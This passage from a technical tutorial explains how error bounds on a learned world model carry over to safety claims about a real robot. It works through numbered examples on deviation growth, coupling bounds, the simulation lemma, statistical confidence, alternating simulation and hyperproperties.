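The guarantee is weaker if the engineer instead checks the network first and accounts for the error afterwards. The check shows that predictions stay at or above 1.5 metres, and subtracting the largest deviation, 0.25 metres, leaves 1.25. But these two worst cases can't happen together. The prediction is at 1.5 metres only at the start, when the deviation is zero, and it has moved away from the wall by the time the deviation is large. The widened abstraction never combines the two because it follows the robot's possible positions directly.

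The difference is larger when the network is steep in only part of its domain. Suppose a network predicts 1.7 for every distance up to 1.9 and 2.0 for every distance from 2.1, with a straight line in between. The slope of that line gives the network a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. If the engineer added the error afterwards, the deviation could exceed the margin after 5 steps. But the network maps all of [1.5, 2.5] to [1.7, 2.0], and widening this range by the error gives [1.65, 2.05], which is inside the starting range, so the proof covers every horizon.

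Large cells can reverse this advantage. Suppose a network predicts no movement, d′ = d, and the cells have their original width of 0.5 metres. With an error of 0.05, the cell [1.5, 2.0] gets an arrow to [1.0, 1.5], which gets an arrow to the unsafe cell. The checker reports a possible violation after two steps, even though the robot needs more than ten to drift that far, because the abstraction treats a robot that has just entered a cell as if it could be anywhere in it. With cells 0.05 metres wide, the check covers ten steps, as the worst-case rule does.

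Geng and colleagues added their error bound after computing the reachable states, and lost most of their CartPole proofs as a result. They could not have included the bound at every step, because a conformal bound covers the total deviation over a run without separating out how much error each step contributes.

### When the errors are in probabilities

For a network that predicts probabilities, the engineer can again use the total variation distance as the one-step error. If this distance is at most δ for every state the system can be in, how much can this error change the probability of a collision within T steps?

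A technique called coupling gives the answer. The engineer imagines running the model and the environment side by side, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. If both are in the same state, they can move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that they are still together after T steps is therefore at least (1 − δ)^T. A collision can occur in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most

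1 − (1 − δ)^T.

The same limit holds for any other event that depends only on the first T steps.

Per-step distances on the two links add up. If the abstraction is within 0.001 of the network, and the network is within 0.004 of the environment, then the abstraction is within 0.005 of the environment. Over 100 steps, the failure probabilities of the abstraction and the environment can then differ by at most 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 0.394. If the model checker computed a failure probability of 0.01, the engineer can claim only that the real one is at most 0.404. To claim at most 0.05 over 100 steps, the engineer would need a combined distance of about 0.0004 per step.

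Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the same formula from the overlap between two distributions, which is 1 minus their total variation distance. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap remains after each step. Their result compares the states at one moment, so the engineer makes the collision state permanent to include earlier collisions. Their two-state example reaches the limit. In safety terms, the model in that example predicts that a robot never collides, while the real robot collides with probability δ at every step.

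Including δ in the abstraction can help here too. Suppose an abstraction has three cells, "far", "near" and "collision". The model predicts that a robot in "far" stays there and a robot in "near" returns to "far". The engineer lets nature move a probability of 0.005 to other cells at each step, but rules out a direct move from "far" to "collision" because she knows the robot can't make it. A collision from "far" then takes two unlikely moves in a row, and its probability within 100 steps is about 0.25%. Adding the error afterwards would give 39.4%. The improvement depends on the direct move being impossible for the real robot, not just absent from the model.

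For a deterministic robot, the probabilistic rule is often useless, because any difference between the predicted and actual next distance, even a millimetre, makes the total variation distance 1. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the environment randomly adds or subtracts 0.50 metres and the model randomly adds or subtracts 0.51, the total variation distance is 1 but the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 metres.

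This bounds only the average deviation. With a Wasserstein error of 0.05 per step and L = 0.8, the average deviation at any step is at most 0.25 metres, but the robot could still deviate by 0.5 metres half the time. The same numbers guaranteed safety forever when 0.05 was the largest error, but here they only limit the collision probability to 50% at each step.

### Averages and the simulation lemma

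A uniform bound on δ is hard to get, because a single poorly predicted state can make the bound large. A bound on the average of δ over the right states is enough for a claim about probability.

To see which states are right, consider a series of mixed runs. In each one, the environment controls the first t steps and the model controls the rest. With t = 0 the run comes entirely from the model, and with t = T it comes entirely from the environment. Two neighbouring mixtures differ in just one step, which starts from wherever the environment has taken the robot by then. Switching that step changes the collision probability by at most the average total variation distance over those states. Adding up all T changes gives

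|P_env − P_model| ≤ δ̄₀ + δ̄₁ + … + δ̄_{T−1},

where P_env and P_model are the collision probabilities, and δ̄ₜ is the average distance over the states that the policy visits in the environment at step t.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses a version for a fixed number of steps. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead takes the average over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. Both averages are valid. The engineer can sample the states visited inside the model without running the robot, but has to put the robot in each of them to measure the error.

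Suppose the distance is 0.0001 in 99% of the states visited at each step and 0.2 in the other 1%. The average is about 0.0021, so over 100 steps the collision probability changes by at most 0.21. The uniform bound would use 0.2 for every state and guarantee nothing.

The network's average distance from the environment over the training data does not bound its average distance under a new policy, which may spend more time where the network is inaccurate. Suppose the distance is 0.5 near the wall and 0.0001 elsewhere. If the training runs spent 0.1% of their steps near the wall, the training average is 0.0006, and the engineer might expect a change of at most 0.06 over 100 steps. But with the same network, a new policy that spends 10% of its steps near the wall has an average of 0.05, and the sum over 100 steps is 5, which gives no guarantee.

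*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for this situation. It adds the error under the policy that collected the data to a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from that policy. Even if the two policies are identical, the average error on the training data tends to be too low, so the engineer needs new runs under the final policy, as with a conformal bound.

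The original simulation lemma concerns the total reward that a policy earns, with later rewards discounted. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the model predicts the rewards correctly, the lemma limits the error in the total to

γδ / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic. The original proof allows the model to misplace another δ of its probability at every step, so the misplaced amount can exceed the entire probability. Keeping track of the overlap avoids this and gives the limit

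1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. For δ = 0.005, the original limit is 49.5 and the new one is 33.1. For δ = 0.02, they are 198 and 66.4, so only the new limit is below 100 and therefore informative. These limits differ from the collision bound because a run can earn a reward at every step but counts as a collision only once. Delgrange and colleagues' discounted bound for latent models has only one factor of 1 − γ for the same reason.

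The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) derive a bound that counts only errors that affect the predicted value, such as the collision probability. The bound uses the change in this value when the environment replaces the model for one step. The total error is at most the largest such change divided by 1 − γ. If the network sends a distant robot to the wrong neighbouring cell, but that cell has the same collision probability as the correct one, the error counts as zero, whereas total variation would count it in full.

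### A certificate that includes model error

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) combines several of these ideas in a method called Carol. Carol trains a policy together with a world model and certifies a lower bound on the policy's total reward when an adversary slightly alters its observations. It does not certify safety. Yang et al. tested it on four simulated walking and running machines.

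At each time step, Carol encloses the possible next states in a box and enlarges the box by ε, an allowance for model error. The next step starts from the enlarged box, so the calculation correctly carries earlier errors forward. But some errors can exceed ε, because Yang and colleagues choose it so that the error at each step stays below ε with probability 90%.

According to their theorem, a run stays inside the boxes for T steps with probability at least 0.9^T, which is 35% for 10 steps and 12% for 20. To account for the remaining runs, the theorem subtracts (1 − 0.9^T) · C from the certified reward. C depends on the largest possible model error and on a sum of Lipschitz terms, like the one in the worst-case rule. Carol's model error therefore affects the guarantee both while a run is inside the boxes and after it leaves them.

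The paper's plots show the certified reward before this subtraction. For a safety property, the same coverage would leave up to 65% of runs without a guarantee after 10 steps. To keep 95% of runs inside the boxes for 100 steps, the error would have to stay below ε with 99.95% probability at each step.

The theorem also requires the 90% to hold for every state and action. Yang and colleagues held out 20% of their recorded data for testing, and a share of those test transitions is only an average across states and actions. If the large errors are concentrated in one region, the error may exceed ε at every step of a run that enters it.

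The constant C is also missing a term, because the proof multiplies an existing deviation by L_E · L_π at each step, where L_E is the model's Lipschitz constant and L_π the policy's. That product covers the effect of a changed action but not the direct effect of a changed state. For a policy that always takes the same action, L_π is 0 and the formula gives no growth, even if the model doubles every deviation. The factor should be L_E(1 + L_π), as in *On Training in Imagination*.

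Carol's certificates weaken quickly as the horizon grows. It gives no good certificate once the horizon reaches 10 steps for the four-legged Ant, or 20 steps for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the adversary's accumulating effect and to boxes that include states the system can't reach. When they set the model error to zero, the certified rewards rise, and Walker2d gets reasonable certificates over longer horizons.

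### Failure probability and confidence

If the engineer estimated the distances of 0.001 and 0.004 in the earlier example from data, each with 95% confidence, then each estimate has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%, whether or not the two data sets are independent. The engineer can therefore claim, with at least 90% confidence, that the probability of a collision within 100 steps is at most 0.404.

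For 95% confidence in the combined claim, the engineer can require 97.5% confidence in each estimate. In a test without disagreements, getting the same bound at the higher confidence level takes only about 23% more runs.

The two numbers in the claim describe different risks. The 0.404 means that, if the data gave valid bounds, at most about 40 runs in 100 end in a collision on average. The 0.10 is the risk that the data were misleading. In that case the failure probability can be much higher for every robot that relies on the same data, so operating more robots doesn't spread this risk. Adding the two numbers to get 0.504 hides the difference, as marginal coverage does in conformal prediction.

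### Bounds that don't fit together

Even when both links have statistical bounds, the engineer can't always add them. Suppose a PAC test shows that an automaton disagrees with the network on at most 1% of random command words, and conformal prediction shows that the robot stays within 0.1 metres of the network's prediction in 95% of its daily runs. These bounds don't imply that at most 6% of daily runs go wrong, because the commands in daily runs may be distributed differently from the random words in the PAC test.

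But the 1% bound applies to words drawn at random, while the 5% bound applies to runs under the robot's policy. As in the morning-route example, the automaton may be wrong on every daily run. To combine the bounds, the engineer has to test the automaton on command sequences from the same kind of runs used for the conformal calibration.

The bounds also measure different things. The automaton only accepts or rejects a word, so it cannot represent a deviation of 0.1 metres. If the network's output rule is "the distance falls below 1 metre", a predicted distance of 1.05 metres counts as safe, even though the real distance could be 0.95. The engineer therefore has to extract the automaton for the stricter rule "the distance falls below 1.1 metres". If the checker then finds no accepted word, a collision requires either a disagreement between automaton and network or a deviation of more than 0.1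 metres. With both bounds measured on the same kind of runs, at most 6% of runs collide.

The time spans must match too. Applying a conformal bound for 20-step runs five times doesn't cover a 100-step run, because only the first block starts with no deviation. An engineer with a per-step bound can extend it to longer runs using the rules above.

### What each pair of links supports

The table assumes that the property passed the check with the error included, and that any statistical bounds use the same kind of runs.

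| First link | Second link proved | Second link statistical | Second link only tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Every run in the domain has the property | With stated confidence, at most a stated share of runs violates the property | The network has the property; there is no bound for the environment |
| Probabilistically faithful | With stated confidence, at most a stated share of runs violates the property | The same kind of claim, after adding the shares and the chances of an invalid bound | A statistical bound for the network; none for the environment |
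| Empirically faithful | No bound on violations | No bound on violations | No bound on violations |

"Proved" here means proved against equations, so the claim reaches a physical robot only if the robot obeys them.

In the bottom row, a better second link still helps when the checker finds a violation. Suppose the engineer replays a counterexample and the network predicts a distance of 0.7 metres. If a proof limits the deviation to 0.25 metres, the real robot will be at most 0.95 metres from the wall, so the violation is real. A statistical bound doesn't justify this conclusion, because it applies to runs drawn at random and this one came from the checker's search. With only a statistical bound, the engineer has to try the commands on the robot, preferably with padding in front of the wall.

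## Which safety claims survive each link

For the robot near the wall, the one-step error is at most 0.05 metres, and the robot never deviates from the network's prediction by more than 0.25 metres. As before, the labels are right and the robot stays in the domain where the error bound holds. Some types of claim about the network can still hold for the robot despite this error if their wording is changed slightly, while others fail however small the error is.

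### Never unsafe within a time limit

"The robot never comes within a metre of the wall in the next T steps" is the easiest claim to transfer. If the abstraction is sound, a proof of the claim on the abstraction also holds for the network. To extend the claim to the environment, the engineer enlarges the unsafe region by the largest possible deviation, 0.25 metres, before running the checker. The region then covers distances below 1.25 metres instead of 1. In the robot's original table, the cell [1.0, 1.5] contains some of these distances, so it becomes unsafe. A robot that starts in [1.5, 2.0] still passes, but one that starts in [1.0, 1.5], which used to pass with zero margin, now fails.

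If the deviation grows over time, as it can with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the enlargement can grow with it. Using the final enlargement throughout is also valid, but it rejects some safe robots.

Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, give the rule for any property defined over a fixed number of steps. Let A be the set of acceptable output sequences, and ε the largest deviation between the model's outputs and the system's. The engineer shrinks A to the sequences that remain acceptable when every output moves by up to ε, which enlarges forbidden regions and shrinks required ones. If the model's run is in the shrunken set, the system's run is in A.

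Haesaert and colleagues use an office with two heated zones as their case study. Both temperatures should reach the range from 20.5 to 21 degrees and stay there. The abstract model leaves out the noise and the outdoor temperature, so they design the controller for a range that is narrower by ε at each end. The original range is half a degree wide, so no target would remain if ε were above 0.25.

A region can be forbidden in one part of a property and required in another. Suppose a robot must leave a loading zone within five steps of entering it, and may move its arm only inside the zone. The exit rule needs an enlarged zone, because the robot may have entered when the network predicts that it is just outside, while the arm rule needs a smaller one. The abstraction therefore needs two labels for the zone, where the original property had one.

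### Never unsafe at any time

A safety claim with no time limit requires the deviation to stay bounded for ever. Contraction is enough to ensure this, as the robot's limit of 0.25 metres shows. Haesaert and colleagues prove the same for two random systems that share a source of noise, provided their noise terms never differ by more than a fixed amount.

The engineer can also look for an invariant, a set of states that the robot can't leave even with the worst error at every step. For the network d′ = 0.8d + 0.4 and a one-step error e, the distances from a to b form an invariant if

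0.8a + 0.4 − e ≥ a and 0.8b + 0.4 + e ≤ b,

which means a ≤ 2 − 5e and b ≥ 2 + 5e. Since a has to be at least 1, the claim survives any error up to 0.2 metres. With exactly that error, a robot that starts between 1 and 3 metres stays between them for ever. On the wet floor the error is 0.3, too large for any safe invariant.

An abstraction that tracks an expanding system closely for all time may not exist. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Pola and Tabuada, 2007) proves that if a system's trajectories converge when they receive the same inputs, it has an abstraction in which the system and the abstraction can each match the other's moves to within a chosen precision. For systems without disturbances, *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) adds that the abstraction is finite if the state space is bounded.

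In Pola and Tabuada's counterexample, dx/dt = x, the distance between two trajectories grows exponentially. An abstraction with countably many states has too few to give each starting point its own, so some two starting points share an abstract state. Their trajectories eventually move too far apart for one abstract state to be close to both. A sound abstraction can still exist because it doesn't have to match the system in both directions, but it needs extra transitions, which may lead to the unsafe region.

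For the real robot, "never unsafe" becomes "never unsafe while the one-step error stays within its bound". The condition matters more for this claim than for one about a short run, because wear can increase the error over an unlimited time.

### Eventually reaching safety

Suppose the robot starts 1.5 metres from the wall and has to get at least 1.95 metres away. The network predicts that it will do so on the 11th step. But the earlier robot that falls 0.05 metres short of every one-step prediction settles at 1.75 metres and never reaches 1.95 metres.

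The claim still holds for an easier target. If the robot only has to get 1.7 metres away, the engineer checks that the network reaches 1.95 metres, which leaves room for the full deviation of 0.25 metres. The real robot then reaches its target by step 11. The engineer can lower this bound to step 8 by using the smaller maximum deviation at each earlier step.

The engineer needs a deadline because the deviation may keep growing. If a network without contraction predicts progress of 0.04 metres per step and the error can reach 0.05 metres per step, the real robot may move backwards. With a deadline, the engineer can bound the deviation up to that step and check whether the predicted progress exceeds it.

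For the first link, every path of the abstraction has to reach the target by the deadline. This often requires smaller cells than a collision check does, because the abstraction has extra paths, such as the one that never leaves [2.5, 3.0].

### Some action can always prevent harm

This claim is about what a controller could do, so the order of choices matters. Suppose a robot must dodge an obstacle on a slippery floor, where it may drift left or right and is safe only if it dodges in the opposite direction. For every drift there is a safe action, but the robot has to choose before it knows the drift, so no action is guaranteed to be safe.

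Ordinary simulation doesn't keep this order. It requires only that one system can match each transition of the other, and the match may choose both the action and the disturbance. Pola and Tabuada show the consequence with a system whose state x lies between 0 and 2 and follows

dx/dt = −2x + 2uv.

The controller chooses u between 1 and 2, and a disturbance sets v between 0.4 and 1. The printed equation has uv instead of 2uv, but the paper's numbers require the factor of 2. The abstraction has the states 0, 1 and 2, each standing for the real states within 0.6 of it. The goal is to get from 0 to abstract state 1 or 2 in one time unit.

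The abstraction has arrows from 0 to both targets. If the disturbance is 1, the real system can follow either arrow, since u = 1 takes it to 0.865 and u = 2 takes it to 1.73. If the disturbance is 0.4, u = 1 takes it only to 0.346, which is too low to count as state 1, while u = 2 takes it to 0.692, which does count. So only u = 2 is reliable, but the two systems still match under ordinary approximate bisimulation, which doesn't distinguish the actions.

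An alternating simulation restores the order. It pairs abstract states with system states whose outputs differ by at most ε, and requires the following for each pair:

- for every abstract action there is a system action,
- such that, for every disturbance in the system,
- the abstraction has an arrow for its action to a partner of the system's next state.

The system's action comes before the disturbance, so it has to work for every possible disturbance. In the example, u = 1 can't stand in for the abstract action that leads only to state 1, because a disturbance of 0.4 takes the system to a state that isn't a partner of 1. Because of this requirement, a strategy that keeps the abstraction safe gives a strategy that keeps the system safe, with the usual margin ε.

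*Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010) points out that the approximate versions of the two relations coincide for deterministic systems. The alternating version is still usually needed, because most abstractions have several arrows for one action, and on the second link the one-step error acts as a disturbance even if the network has none. Suppose the network predicts that braking will stop the robot 1.02 metres from the wall and reversing will take it to 1.30. Both actions are safe in the network. With an error of 0.05, braking may leave the real robot at 0.97 metres, so only reversing is guaranteed to be safe.

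Haesaert and colleagues construct the real controller, which runs the abstract model alongside the system and translates each abstract action into a real one. In the office example, the translation adjusts the heating to correct the difference between the real and abstract temperatures. If the two states no longer satisfy the relation, a recovery controller takes over, and the theorem does not cover the rest of that run.

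The claim about the world should name the controller, as in "this controller keeps the robot safe for every error up to 0.05 metres". The controller must also be able to determine the right abstract state from its sensor readings. If two situations produce the same readings, the controller needs one action that is safe in both.

### Failure probability at most p

A probability claim usually survives with a weaker bound. The underlying definitions start from probabilistic bisimulation, which relates two states if they have the same labels and move into each group of related states with exactly the same probability. Estimated probabilities are never exact, so researchers allow a tolerance. The best-known version in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) relates two states with tolerance δ if their labels agree and, for every set of states,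 each state's probability of moving into the set is at most δ higher than the other's probability of moving into states related to those in the set.

The probability that any given k-step property holds differs between two such states by at most the coupling limit from the previous section. Spork and colleagues give an example where the difference equals this limit.

This relation doesn't allow labels or outputs to differ slightly, which makes it a poor fit for a robot whose distance is always a few centimetres off. Haesaert and colleagues therefore use two tolerances. Related states have outputs within ε of each other, and at each step the next states are related again with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorem gives

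P(system's run is in A) ≥ P(model's run is in A shrunk by ε) − γ,

where 1 − γ = (1 − δ)^(N+1) and the property covers steps 0 to N. As before, both tolerances add up along a chain of models.

The engineer can trade one tolerance for the other. Suppose the robot moves by the network's formula plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. She picks a noise limit c and treats larger noise as a failure of the relation. Noise within the limit can shift the robot by at most c/(1 − 0.8), or 5c. Over 1,000 steps this gives:

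| Noise limit c | Largest deviation ε | Probability γ that the noise exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 m | 0.3 m | 93% |
| 0.08 m | 0.4 m | 6% |
| 0.10 m | 0.5 m | 0.06% |

A start in [1.5, 2.0] has a margin of 0.5 metres, so the engineer can use the last row and claim a collision probability of at most 0.06%. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the same method would give almost no guarantee. If the checker finds a failure probability of p for the enlarged unsafe region, the engineer can claim a real-world failure probability of at most p + γ. If the engineer estimated δ from data, the claim also needs a confidence level.

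### Probability zero and unlimited time

Suppose a model has a "safe" state with no exit, so its probability of ever failing is 0. In the real environment, the system leaks from that state into failure with probability one in a million at each step. After T steps, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^T.

With a one-step error of one in a million, the failure probability is about 0.01% after 100 steps, 1% after 10,000 and 63% after a million, or about 28 hours at ten steps per second. Without a time limit, the error changes the failure probability from 0 to 1.

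Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, show that a slight change to any model with a positive probability of staying safe for ever can reduce that probability to 0 from every starting state. In the changed model, each step has a small probability δ of jumping to a random state that may be unsafe. The result holds for any δ above 0, however small.

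An absorbing set is one that a process never leaves once it is inside. Tkachev and Abate prove, for closed and bounded safe regions under a mild continuity condition, that the probability of staying safe for ever is 0 from every starting state exactly when the region contains no absorbing set. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) includes the same result. A network with added Gaussian noise, like those of Adams and colleagues, has no absorbing set in any bounded region, because the noise can carry the state out from anywhere. The claim that such a network never leaves the region is therefore false for the network itself, regardless of the environment.

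If the engineer gives the leak an interval from 0 to 10⁻⁶ in an interval MDP, the checker uses the upper end as the worst case and reports a failure probability of 1. This is correct for the claim as stated, but a time limit would make the claim useful again.

The other remedy is a task that ends. Spork and colleagues describe three states that are related with an arbitrarily small tolerance, yet reach a goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. The relation allows this because it can pair a state that never reaches the goal with one that has a tiny chance at every step. They avoid the problem by giving all states that can't reach the goal a label of their own, so that such pairs are no longer related. The two probabilities then differ by at most

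δ · E(N),

where E(N) is the expected number of steps until the system reaches the goal or a state that can't reach it.

The "goal" can be a collision. Suppose a robot takes 50 steps on average to either dock or collide, and δ is 0.0001. Then the probability that it ever collides changes by at most 0.005. But the engineer must know that a docked robot can't collide in the real environment, for example because a mechanical lock holds it. If the robot can slip out of the dock with probability one in a million per step, the labels differ and the bound doesn't apply.

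The same problem can arise inside a model checker, which often merges bisimilar states to save time. Two safe states without exits have the same label and behave identically, so merging them is correct for the model. But if the real system can leave one of them, their long-run behaviour is completely different. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter relation that excludes such pairs. It requires a way of linking the random choices of two runs so that they eventually reach the same state with probability 1, which is impossible for runs that start in two separate states without exits.

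The following year, *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proved that two bisimilar states stay nearly equivalent under all small enough changes in the probabilities if and only if they satisfy this condition. The paper also covers states that aren't bisimilar. In one example, two states differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities raises the difference to 1. The paper's polynomial-time algorithm finds all such pairs and adds little to the time needed to compute the distances. An engineer could run it on an abstraction with estimated probabilities before merging its states.

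### Claims that compare runs

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, concern several runs at once. One kind applies to any two runs, such as "two robots that start within 0.1 metres of each other are never more than 0.5 metres apart". If a sound abstraction satisfies this requirement, so does the network, because every run of the network is also a run of the abstraction. In the environment, each robot can deviate from the network's prediction by 0.25 metres, so the claim weakens to "never more than 1 metre apart".

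Claims of the form "for every run there is another" can fail even at the first link. Suppose a hospital robot carries either medicine or paper, and nobody watching its route should be able to tell which. For every run with medicine, there must be a run with paper that takes the same route, and vice versa. In the abstraction, the robot can take the left or the right corridor with either load, so the claim holds. In the network, the robot always goes left with medicine and right with paper. The abstraction includes both of these runs, so it is sound, but anyone who sees the network's robot turn left knows that it is carrying medicine.

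This requirement is an example of possibilistic noninterference, which *An algebra of alignment for relational verification* (2022) lists among the useful properties of the form "for every run there is another". The abstraction can satisfy such a property even if the network does not, because the required second run may be one that the abstraction adds and the network lacks. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) proves a corresponding result for compilers. Refinement, in which every run of the compiled program matches one of the source program, is enough for claims about any two runs. For claims that every run has a matching second run, the proof also needs a bisimulation, in which each program can match the other's steps.

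Research on concurrent programs has found similar gaps. According to *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019), the standard correctness condition for shared data structures is equivalent to refinement and doesn't preserve hyperproperties. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) shows that even step-by-step simulation can fail to preserve some hyperproperties when runs can be infinite, and adds a progress condition to prevent this.

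On the second link, an error bound for a deterministic network and environment guarantees that every real run has a predicted run close to it, and vice versa. The hospital claim would then survive in a weaker form, with routes that are nearly the same. A model with disturbances, like those in conformance testing, usually guarantees only that every real run has a predicted run close to it. The model may also allow runs that the real system never produces, so the hospital claim can fail for the same reason as on the first link.

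### When a violation counts

If the checker finds a violation, the engineer replays it on the network, as described earlier, and then in the environment. Each result counts against a different part of the chain:

- If the network doesn't follow the path, the abstraction is too coarse.
- If the network follows it but the robot doesn't, the network is wrong about the robot, and the run is useful training data.
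- If the robot follows it too, the robot itself violates the property.

A path that the network doesn't follow may still be worth trying on the robot. Suppose a coarse abstraction has an extra arrow from [1.5, 2.0] to [1.0, 1.5]. The network never makes this move, but the robot on the wet floor makes it on its first step.

Enlarging the unsafe region also makes the checker report paths that may not violate the original property. If the network predicts 1.1 metres on a reported path, that prediction is inside the enlarged region but outside the original one. If the deviation is proven to be at most 0.25 metres, a prediction below 0.75 metres means a real violation. Between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, only a run on the robot can show whether the violation is real.

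The claim determines what the engineer has to replay. One finite run is enough to show a collision. If the claim is that something eventually happens, with no deadline, the counterexample is an endless run, which no experiment can complete. If the claim is about any two runs, the counterexample is a pair of runs.

Testing a probability claim takes many runs. If a collision path has a probability of 2% in both the network and the robot, it takes 149 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the collision at least once. One safe run shows very little, and one collision doesn't refute a claim that the failure probability is at most 3%.

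A counterexample to "some action can always prevent harm" is a strategy for the disturbance that defeats every choice of action. A single crash does not refute the claim, because another action might have prevented it. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* uses the same idea of a counterexample for claims of the form "for every run there is another".

| Claim checked | What the first link needs | What the second link adds | Claim about the world |
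|---|---|---|---|
| Never unsafe within T steps | Sound abstraction | Largest deviation within T steps, added to the unsafe region | Never unsafe within T steps |
| Never unsafe | Sound abstraction | Contraction with enough margin, or an invariant that tolerates the error | Never unsafe while the error stays within its bound |
| Eventually safe | Sound abstraction whose paths all reach the target by a deadline | Deviation up to the deadline, used to shrink the target before checking | Reaches the original target by the deadline |
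| Some action can always prevent harm | Alternating simulation | Actions that work for every possible error | A named controller prevents harm |
| Failure probability at most p within T steps | Sound intervals or a bound on the difference in probabilities | Tolerances for distance and probability | Failure probability at most p + γ within T steps |
| Failure probability zero for ever | Sound abstraction | Proof that the real system can't leave a safe set | Failure probability zero for ever; without the proof, only a bound for limited time |
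| Any two runs stay close | Sound abstraction | Twice the largest deviation | Any two runs stay within a larger distance |
| For every run there is another | Bisimulation | A match in both directions | For every run there is another that is nearly the same |
| A violation exists | Replay on the network | Replay in the environment | The real system can violate the property |
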